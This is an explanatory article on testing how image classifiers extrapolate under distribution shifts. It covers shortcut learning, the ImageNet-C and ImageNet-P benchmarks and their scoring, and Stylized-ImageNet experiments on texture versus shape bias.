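# Testing whether a model extrapolates correctly with distribution shifts and perturbations

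## What a robustness test can show about extrapolation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by training a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels people have given to a large set of example pictures. Two networks can match those labels equally well and still behave differently on pictures unlike the examples. Behaviour on such unfamiliar pictures is called extrapolation, and it is correct when the labelling rule people intended still holds there and the network follows it. Robustness tests try to measure this by changing pictures in ways that don't change the correct label, then counting how many the network still labels correctly.

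Much of this research uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part that became the standard benchmark, which consists of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled by hand with one of 1,000 object categories. Researchers train a network on 1.28 million images and usually test it on 50,000 separate validation images. They report accuracy or its complement, error. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.

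A few networks come up repeatedly. AlexNet, from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), has five convolutional layers (layers that slide small pattern detectors across the image) and 60 million adjustable numbers. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network from the family introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. A vision transformer, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

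The winning top-5 error in the yearly ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The usual figure for human error, 5.1%, comes from one well-practised annotator and a sample of 1,500 images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with 4.94% error, but cautioned that beating the human figure on this dataset does not mean that machine vision outperforms human vision in general.

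### Two rules that fit the same data

Researchers usually split one pool of images at random into a training set and a test set, so both follow the same distribution (the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). Such a test can detect a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that has learned a rule that works for the wrong reason, as long as that reason holds throughout the pool. If two rules give different answers on a fraction ε of the images in a distribution, their accuracies on that distribution differ by at most ε. When ε is zero, testing on more images from the same pool cannot distinguish them.

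Suppose two classifiers sort photographs into 16 equally common classes, one using only shape and the other only texture, and each scores 95%. Both can do well because an elephant in an ordinary photograph has an elephant's outline and an elephant's skin, and either is enough to identify it. Suppose a test then keeps every outline but replaces every texture with one drawn at random from the 16 classes. The shape classifier still scores 95%. The texture classifier's answer is now unrelated to the correct label, so its accuracy falls to one in 16, or 6.25%, the same as random guessing.

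| | Ordinary images | Random textures |
|---|---|---|
| Shape classifier | 95% | 95% |
| Texture classifier | 95% | about 6% |

The shape classifier looks better in the table only because people meant the label to name the object. Someone who wanted to detect materials would judge the other classifier better. The ordinary images don't show which rule was intended.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the texture classifier's behaviour its usual name, shortcut learning, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. test data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They demonstrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network had learned to classify by location,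 so it did very well on new images with the same layout but was no better than chance once the positions no longer matched the classes. The same article describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

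A robustness test can distinguish only between rules that give different answers on its images. In the stars and moons images, the stars are larger than the moons, so counting white pixels would work as well as using shape or location. If the size of the objects is randomised, pixel counting fails but the location rule still works. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore always depends on the change being tested. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut.

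Real scores are also harder to interpret than 95% and 6%. Suppose a network scores 50% on the random textures. It might use texture on about half of the images, or it might equally use shape throughout but extract it badly when the surface looks strange. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives an example of the second explanation. Its test set spreads artificial cues evenly over the classes, so that they no longer predict the answer. The clean baseline, the comparison model without the planted shortcuts, had never relied on noise, but even it did significantly worse when the cue was noise.

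A robustness test can help show why a model fails if it records which wrong answer the model gives. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements. During training, each task appears with its own irrelevant visual cue. During testing, the cue for one task appears with the instruction for another. The paper reports both the success rate and a shortcut rate, which is the share of these mismatched trials in which the robot attempts the task that goes with the cue. If the robot starts the right task but drops the object, the trial counts as a failure but not as a shortcut.

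### Average case and worst case

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. An input is out-of-distribution for a model if the model's training data contained few or no inputs of that kind. A perturbation is any change to an input that should leave its correct answer the same, though some papers use the word only for small changes. Most of the literature studies two kinds of perturbation. Corruptions degrade an image in the way that noise, blur, weather or compression does, and the tester applies them without reference to the model. Adversarial perturbations are small changes found by searching for ones that make a particular model fail.

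These call for different measures. Let *f* be a classifier, let *x* and *y* be an image and its label from the ordinary distribution *D*, and let *C* be a set of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

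In words: pick a corruption about as often as it occurs in the world, apply it to a random image, note whether the classifier still gives the right label, and average over many such draws. For adversarial robustness they give

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here δ is a pattern of changes to the pixel values, and ‖δ‖ₚ measures its size. With *p* = ∞, for example, the size is the largest change to any single value. The budget *b* keeps the pattern small. The minimum over all permitted patterns gives the worst case, which is the result under the most damaging pattern.

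Read literally, that second formula adds one and the same pattern to every image. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, treats this as a special case, the "universal" perturbation. In his general definition, the attacker looks for a separate δ for each image, the one that maximises the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) within the budget. Written as an accuracy, the minimum then moves inside the average:

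$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right],$$

where **1** equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This number can never be higher than the one-pattern version, because an attacker free to choose for each image could always choose the same pattern every time.

Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If a classifier scores 90% under nine equally common corruptions and 10% under a tenth, its average is 82% but its worst case is 10%. A manufacturer whose cameras face ordinary weather will care mostly about the average, while the operator of a filter that people are trying to evade will care more about the worst case. The two formulas also cover different changes. Corruptions can be severe but are chosen without regard to the model, while adversarial perturbations are tiny and tailored to it, so progress on one may not carry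 over to the other. Modas points out that standard data augmentation (training on altered copies of the training images) does not improve adversarial robustness, even where it helps with particular distortions.

### Two assumptions behind every test

Both formulas keep the original label *y* after the image has changed, which is valid only if the change preserves the right answer. If fog is thick enough to hide a dog, it is unreasonable to expect a model to answer "dog". The usual check is whether people can still name the object, because the labels record what people see in the images.

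In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and networks recognise altered images. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, altered the images in twelve ways, and showed each one to people in a laboratory for 200 milliseconds, over 82,880 trials in all. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale images. People did clearly better under uniform noise, blur and rotation, so at least some of the images the networks got wrong still contained a recognisable object.

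Human recognition is an imperfect check on whether an altered image still shows its object. Showing people the image only briefly keeps the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, but it also means that a person's failure to recognize the object does not prove it is unrecognizable. For adversarial perturbations, researchers commonly use the size of the perturbation δ in place of human judgement and assume that a small enough change is invisible or harmless, though Modas calls perceptibility subjective.

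The other assumption is that the changed input is new to the model. If it isn't, a high score may reflect training on the same change. In the same 2018 experiments, networks trained on one distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. But a ResNet-50 trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Uniform noise therefore tests extrapolation for that network, but is an ordinary i.i.d. test for a network trained on it. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, their benchmark of corrupted ImageNet images, and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. The assumption was easy to defend when models were trained on ImageNet alone, but it is much harder to defend for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

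### The choices a tester makes

The tester first chooses the kind of change, because this determines which rules the test can distinguish. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) say a good test should have a clear distribution shift and a well-defined intended solution. White noise is a clear shift from photographs, but it has no intended solution because no label is correct for it. They also say that most current models should struggle with the test. This saves effort, but examples chosen because models fail on them can't be used to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

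The tester also has to choose how strong to make the change. If it is too mild, every model passes, and if it is too severe, the image no longer shows what the model has to identify. ImageNet-C uses five preset levels for each corruption. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, object that the same setting can have opposite effects on different images, since extra brightness obscures an object in a bright picture and reveals it in a dark one. They instead grade each altered image by how much visual information it has lost, from 0 (the original) to 1 (nothing left), and average accuracy evenly over that range. Using 14 corruptions and 7,718 online participants, they found that none of the models they tested matched people across the whole range, though a few did slightly better than people at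 particular strengths.

A robustness test can score a model on accuracy or on consistency, which is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after the change. Unlike accuracy, consistency can be measured without labels, so an operator can measure it on live data. But consistent predictions can still be wrong, since a classifier that labels every picture "bottle" is perfectly consistent.

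A score also needs a baseline. In a test with 16 classes, 60% accuracy after a change is far above chance and far below a clean accuracy of 95%, and it may be better than people achieve on the same images. ImageNet-C uses AlexNet's errors as its baseline. Shen and colleagues use human accuracy. They plot accuracy against the strength of the change for both people and the model, then divide the area where the human curve lies above the model's by the whole area under the human curve. The score is 1 minus this ratio, so a model that equals or beats the average person at every strength gets a 1.

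In the toy case, a score of 95% on random textures shows that the classifier does not need the right texture, but not that it recognises objects as people do, because a rule based on the background could score just as well if the backgrounds were left unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. They give an example they heard by word of mouth, in which rats seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. The ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. A result on one change also does not necessarily carry over to another, even between networks with the same design and training set. This is because the training data may leave several rules equally good (a condition called underspecification), and separate training runs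 can learn different ones.

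## Building and scoring a corruption test with ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is a fixed set of degraded ImageNet pictures for comparing trained classifiers' robustness to noise, blur, bad weather and poor image processing. Before it appeared, each team chose its own distortions and their strengths, so results from different papers were hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared set partly to stop researchers from reporting only the distortions on which their own method did well.

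### The images and the rules for using them

The set contains 15 types of corruption in four families. The noise family has Gaussian noise (which appears in low light), shot noise (which comes from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause). The blur family has defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly) and zoom (the camera moves towards the object). The weather family has snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness (which varies with daylight). The digital family has contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture), pixelation and JPEG compression.

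Each of the 15 corruption types has five levels of severity, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". A program applies all 75 corruptions to each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, producing 3.75 million test images. Because real fog varies, the program generates a new fog cloud for each image, and it adds similar variation to other corruptions where possible.

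Checking progress on the test corruptions while developing a more robust network would inflate its final score, so the benchmark includes four extra corruptions for development, one per family: speckle noise (stronger on brighter pixels), Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages it, and allows other distortions, such as uniform noise, as well as the usual cropping and mirroring. Blur calls for caution for the same reason as noise, because earlier studies had found that a network fine-tuned (trained further) on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*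 (2025) notes that permitted augmentations can also cause a model to overfit to particular corruptions, which is a milder form of the same problem.

Smaller editions also exist, including CIFAR-10-C, which uses 32-by-32-pixel images. They take much less compute to run, but according to the 2018 version of the paper, results on such small images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

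The scoring starts from top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's single best guess is wrong. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of network *f* under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides objects more often than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

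$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}.$$

Papers give it as a percentage, usually without the percent sign. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A low mCE can come from a network that resists corruption or simply from one that makes few errors on any picture. The relative corruption error tries to remove the second reason by subtracting each network's error on clean images:

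$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

A network can do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5%, and ResNet-50 has one of 23.9%. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's average error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 64%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 64/80, or 80%. But its error has risen by 40.1 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5, so its relative corruption error is 40.1/36.5, or about 110%. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for those images because it gets more of them right, but its lead over AlexNet has shrunk from 19.6 points to 16.

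### What the networks of 2019 could tolerate

The real networks produced similar results. In the table below, VGG-19 is a plain 19-layer convolutional network. In a DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, and a ResNeXt is a ResNet whose blocks have several parallel branches. All the networks trained on clean ImageNet pictures.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
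|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed, and that most of the gain in mCE came from better overall accuracy. DenseNet and ResNeXt were exceptions. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE, so accuracy cannot explain its advantage. Larger DenseNet and ResNeXt models did better still.

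It is hard to tell from an mCE how many mistakes a model makes. But Hendrycks and Dietterich also published AlexNet's average error for each corruption, and multiplying each of ResNet-50's corruption errors by the matching average converts it back into a plain error rate.

| Family | Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%, approx.) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
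| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
| | Shot | 89.4 | 73 | 82 | 107 |
| | Impulse | 92.3 | 77 | 83 | 107 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| | Frosted glass | 82.6 | 74 | 89 | 126 |
| | Motion | 78.6 | 61 | 78 | 107 |
| | Zoom | 79.8 | 64 | 80 | 110 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 68 | 78 | 101 |
| | Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 75 | 97 |
| | Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| | Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
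| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 71 | 89 |
| | Elastic | 64.6 | 55 | 85 | 146 |
| | Pixelation | 71.8 | 55 | 77 | 111 |
| | JPEG | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |

ResNet-50 misclassified 24% of the clean images and about 61% of the corrupted ones, averaged over all 15 corruption types. Changes in brightness did the least harm, raising the error by only about eight percentage points. JPEG compression was the next mildest but still roughly doubled the error. Noise was the worst family, with nearly three in four images misclassified, and frosted-glass blur was about as bad.

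The corruption error column gives a somewhat different impression because it measures progress since AlexNet. ResNet-50 makes about the same number of mistakes under fog as under elastic transformation (54% and 55%), but its corruption error is 66 for fog and 85 for elastic transformation. AlexNet did fairly well on elastic transformation and very badly on fog, so there was more room to improve on fog. The plain error rates are a better guide to which conditions a network can work in.

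Attempts to make ResNet-50 more robust had mixed results. Evening out the local contrast of each picture before classification lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 74.5, and adding texture-altered pictures to the training set lowered it to 69.3. Removing noise from the pictures before classification raised it to 82.1. The noise filter probably also smoothed away fine detail in pictures that had no noise, causing losses on the other corruption families that outweighed the gain on noise and that a noise-only test would have missed.

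### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second set, ImageNet-P, to test much smaller changes. Each sequence in it has more than 30 frames made from one validation image. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. The picture might slide sideways one pixel at a time, rotate, tilt, change size or grow a little brighter. The set uses ten types of perturbation, and every frame remains a good-quality picture.

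The score counts how often the network changes its answer. For *m* sequences of *n* frames each, the flip probability under perturbation *p* is

$$\mathrm{FP}^{f}_{p}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left\{f\big(x^{(i)}_{j}\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\right\},$$

where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame *j* of sequence *i*. Noisy frames do not follow from one another, so for noise the comparison is with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate, or mFR.

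The networks were surprisingly unstable. When the picture changed size slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.6% of the steps, or between four and five times over 30 steps, even though nobody had searched for frames that would make it change.

ImageNet-P can also rank networks differently from ImageNet-C. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). This is partly because the flip rate measures consistency, not accuracy, and partly because the two benchmarks change images in different ways. The two networks have almost the same flip rates under noise, and VGG-19's advantage comes mostly from sliding, rotation, tilt and scaling, none of which are in ImageNet-C.

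Two scores computed on the same frames can move in opposite directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the statistics of a group of images, lowered VGG-19's mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 and its mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1. But ImageNet-P has another measure, the top-5 distance, which records how much the order of the network's five best guesses changes between frames. That score got slightly worse, rising from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't think the two kinds of robustness conflict in general, since DenseNets and ResNeXts improved on both.

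### Where the scores mislead

An average over 15 corruptions can hide a failure on one of them. *From Code to Field* (2025) applied the method to networks that diagnose disease from photographs of mango leaves, with ResNet-101 as the baseline instead of AlexNet. A network called Xception had a lower mCE than the ResNets, but its relative corruption errors were above 130 for several kinds of noise. This means that its accuracy fell more than 1.3 times as much as ResNet-101's under that noise, which would matter to a farmer using a cheap phone camera. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, uses mCE to rank models and reports the worst single drop and the rate of severe failures as measures of risk in use.

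The choice of AlexNet as divisor affects how much each corruption counts toward the mCE. One extra point of error under brightness adds 1.77 points to the brightness corruption error, because AlexNet's error there is only 56.5%, while one extra point under impulse noise adds 1.08 to the impulse noise corruption error. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", and they mention that a baseline with 100% error would turn the mCE into a plain average of errors. That is true for adjusting for difficulty, but the choice of baseline can change the order of two networks. Suppose network A has 40% error under brightness and 80% under impulse noise, and network B has 32% and 90%. A has the lower average error, 60% to 61%, but after division by AlexNet's errors, B has the lower average, at about 77 to 79.

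Relative corruption error is even more sensitive because it divides by AlexNet's drop in accuracy, which can be small. AlexNet lost only 17 points under JPEG compression. SqueezeNet, a very compact network with about the same clean accuracy, lost about 39 points, so its relative corruption error for JPEG is 229.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which applies these measures to forecasting from faulty sensors, also objects to the principle of using a reference model, arguing that a robustness score for comparing designs should depend only on the model under test. Most image papers still follow the original convention, and *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) calls the AlexNet-divided mCE the standard metric for ImageNet-C. Scores with different divisors are not comparable. For example, *VLM-RobustBench* reports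 an mCE of 62.9 for one model using its own reference, so that score's closeness to ResNeXt-101's 62.2 does not show that the two models are similarly robust.

The downloadable images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. A network that is sensitive to compression therefore scores slightly worse under all 15 corruptions, not just the JPEG one. Researchers can instead generate the corruptions with code, as *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) did for a version with 16 broad classes. If they skip the compression, though, their test images will differ slightly from the downloadable ones.

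*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity level 5 because the corruption often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Including images that no network can classify also makes networks look more alike than they are on images where the task is possible. For example, if AlexNet's errors over the five levels are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, and another network's are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 100%, the second network's corruption error is 280/400, or 70%. Without level 5, it would be 180/300, or 60%.

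Some researchers use only severity level 5. This is customary in work on test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts to the test images as they arrive, and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does the same. Others count 19 corruptions by including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich meant for development. An "ImageNet-C score" can therefore be any of several quantities, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports before comparing scores.

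### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent models do far better than those of 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) offers one of the more useful comparisons because it tests several large models in the same way. The DINOv3 model is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters that learned from images without captions. The researchers froze each model, trained a single linear layer on top of it with the ImageNet training set, and tested the result on ImageNet-C.

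The last column of the table below, calculated from AlexNet's published errors, shows what the mCE would be if a model's error stayed at its clean level under every corruption. ResNet-50's row comes from the 2019 results.

| Model | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | mCE if nothing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1.69 billion images selected from 17 billion on Instagram, plus public sets including ImageNet | 88.4 | 19.6 | 15.0 |
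| PEcore | Image–text pairs, 86 billion samples for the largest model | 89.3 | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| DINOv2 | Curated images | 87.3 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Over 40 billion image–text pairs | 89.1 | 30.0 | 14.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images without curation | 85.9 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| Franca | Open datasets | 84.8 | 40.0 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 76.1 | 76.7 | 30.9 |

DINOv3's score is 4.6 points higher than it would be if corruption did no harm. For ResNet-50, the gap is about 46 points. DINOv3's average error on the corrupted pictures is probably around 15 or 16%, compared with 11.6% on clean ones. The newer models were tested on pictures of 448 or 512 pixels a side, which may explain some of the improvement but is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

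The amount of training data does not explain the order. SigLIP 2 was trained on far more images than DINOv3's selected set contains and has slightly better clean accuracy, but it loses more than three times as much to corruption (the gap between the last two columns). The models differ in design, size, training method and data, so we can't tell from the table which of these made the difference.

Large improvements over 2019 don't require web data either. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) describes networks that use multiplication instead of fixed nonlinear functions and were trained on ImageNet alone. The paper reports a score of 42.5 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, and 42.6 for CAFormer-B36, a more conventional network. If those figures are on the usual mCE scale, newer designs and training methods have closed about 60% of the gap between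 ResNet-50 and DINOv3 without extra images.

Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the model. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and found that scores on their 16-class version of ImageNet-C levelled off, with little difference between the stronger models. They also report that average accuracy on ImageNet-C was above or close to 60%, so a typical model still has plenty of room to improve. The case for saturation is much stronger for top models such as DINOv3, which has only a few points left to gain, but weak for networks trained on ImageNet alone. Li and colleagues also argue that the low errors may not reflect extrapolation, since image collections from the web already contain blurred and compressed pictures.

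A model with a good average can still do badly on particular corruptions. CLIP is an older OpenAI model that learned to match web images with their captions, and researchers still use it widely. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C is 55% under brightness but only 13 to 14% under the three kinds of noise, with an average of 25.7%. That average is lower than ResNet-50's 39% over all five levels, probably because papers on test-time adaptation usually report level 5 alone. As in 2019, brightness is the easiest corruption and noise is among the hardest. *SwordBench* reports CLIP's results at each level and finds that Gaussian noise visibly lowers its accuracy from level 3 and shot noise from level 4.

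*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a different measurement. It examines the embedding, the list of numbers that a model produces from a picture and that other programs use for their own tasks. Ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness or contrast, altered the embeddings of six large models from OpenAI and Meta enough for the paper to call the models generally non-robust. An embedding can change without changing the predicted label, and ImageNet-C would not detect such a change. These changes can still matter in practice, because the same edits lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings, and the robustness scores helped to predict by how much.

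## Finding which visual cues a model relies on with Stylized-ImageNet

ImageNet-C measures how often a network misclassifies degraded pictures, but not which features the network uses to recognise them. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied this in convolutional neural networks (CNNs) by separating an object's shape from its surface texture. They built a cue-conflict set of 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, to test which of the two objects a network or person names. They also built Stylized-ImageNet, used mainly for training, which is a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the surface look of a randomly chosen painting.

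### How style transfer makes the images

Both sets come from style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the surface style of another. It uses a network that can already recognise objects, each layer of which produces feature maps. These are grids of numbers that record how strongly a particular pattern appears at each position. The maps preserve the picture's layout, while statistics taken over all positions, such as how often two patterns occur together, discard it and keep something close to texture.

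A program makes each cue-conflict image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels until its feature maps resemble those of, say, a photograph of a cat, and its statistics resemble those of a close-up of elephant skin. The resulting image has a cat's outline and an elephant's surface. Geirhos and colleagues started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, both drawn from 16 everyday categories. Man-made objects often have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle" texture, for example, is a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only objects and textures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so a network's answer to the combined image can't be due to an unrecognisable source picture.

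This method is too slow for over a million pictures, so Stylized-ImageNet uses a faster one called AdaIN. It takes each feature map *X* of the photograph, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and gives it the mean and standard deviation of the painting's map (marked with hats):

$$\hat{X}=\hat{\sigma}\,\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}+\hat{\mu}.$$

A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. Each photograph gets the style of one painting from a collection of 79,434. Making the cue-conflict images with a different method also makes the experiment more convincing, because a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet can't do well on them just by learning the artifacts of one program.

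### Shape bias in people and networks

To score a network, Geirhos and colleagues convert its 1,000 ImageNet classes into the 16 categories. They leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category. If the network names the shape on $n_s$ of the remaining images and the texture on $n_t$, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

A network with a shape-bias score below 50% has a texture bias. The score leaves out answers that match neither category, and there can be many. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that named the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. It named neither on the other 40% of the images.

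People named the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Geirhos and colleagues report 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (another early convolutional network), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks' preference for texture wasn't specific to ImageNet, since a network trained on Open Images, another large collection, had a similar bias.

In earlier, simpler tests, people recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much better than the networks did, but these pictures look so unlike photographs that the networks might have failed for that reason alone. Cue-conflict images are statistically closer to photographs and contain enough information to identify either the shape's class or the texture's class.

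The instructions to the human participants mentioned neither shape nor texture. When the experimenters asked another group to ignore the textures and name the shapes, the results hardly changed. A group told to do the opposite still named the shape more often than the texture, so people seem to find it hard to ignore shape.

### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ImageNet but only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reaches 79.0% there and 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, without further training on them. Learning from stylised images therefore transfers to photographs far better than learning from photographs transfers to stylised images. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet also has a shape bias of 81% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for the ordinary network.

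These results would mean less if the stylised pictures still contained enough local texture to identify the objects. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50 that use only small square windows of a picture and can't relate distant parts of it. The number in each BagNet's name is the width of its largest window in pixels.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ImageNet (%) | Top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
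|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

A network that sees only windows nine pixels wide can reach 70% accuracy on ImageNet, so a network can classify many ordinary photographs without learning object shapes. The same windows are nearly useless on Stylized-ImageNet, so a network that does well there has to combine information from across the picture.

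Geirhos and colleagues then distorted photographs with noise, contrast changes, filters and warping, none of which were used in training. The stylised network kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one under almost all of these distortions, and it approached human performance. The exception was low-pass filtering, which blurs the picture by removing fine detail. The researchers suggest that paintings contain an unusual amount of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges.

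The ImageNet-C results show the same weakness. The last three columns of the table below are corruption errors, so lower is better.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Clean top-1 accuracy (%) | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 56.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 79.0 |
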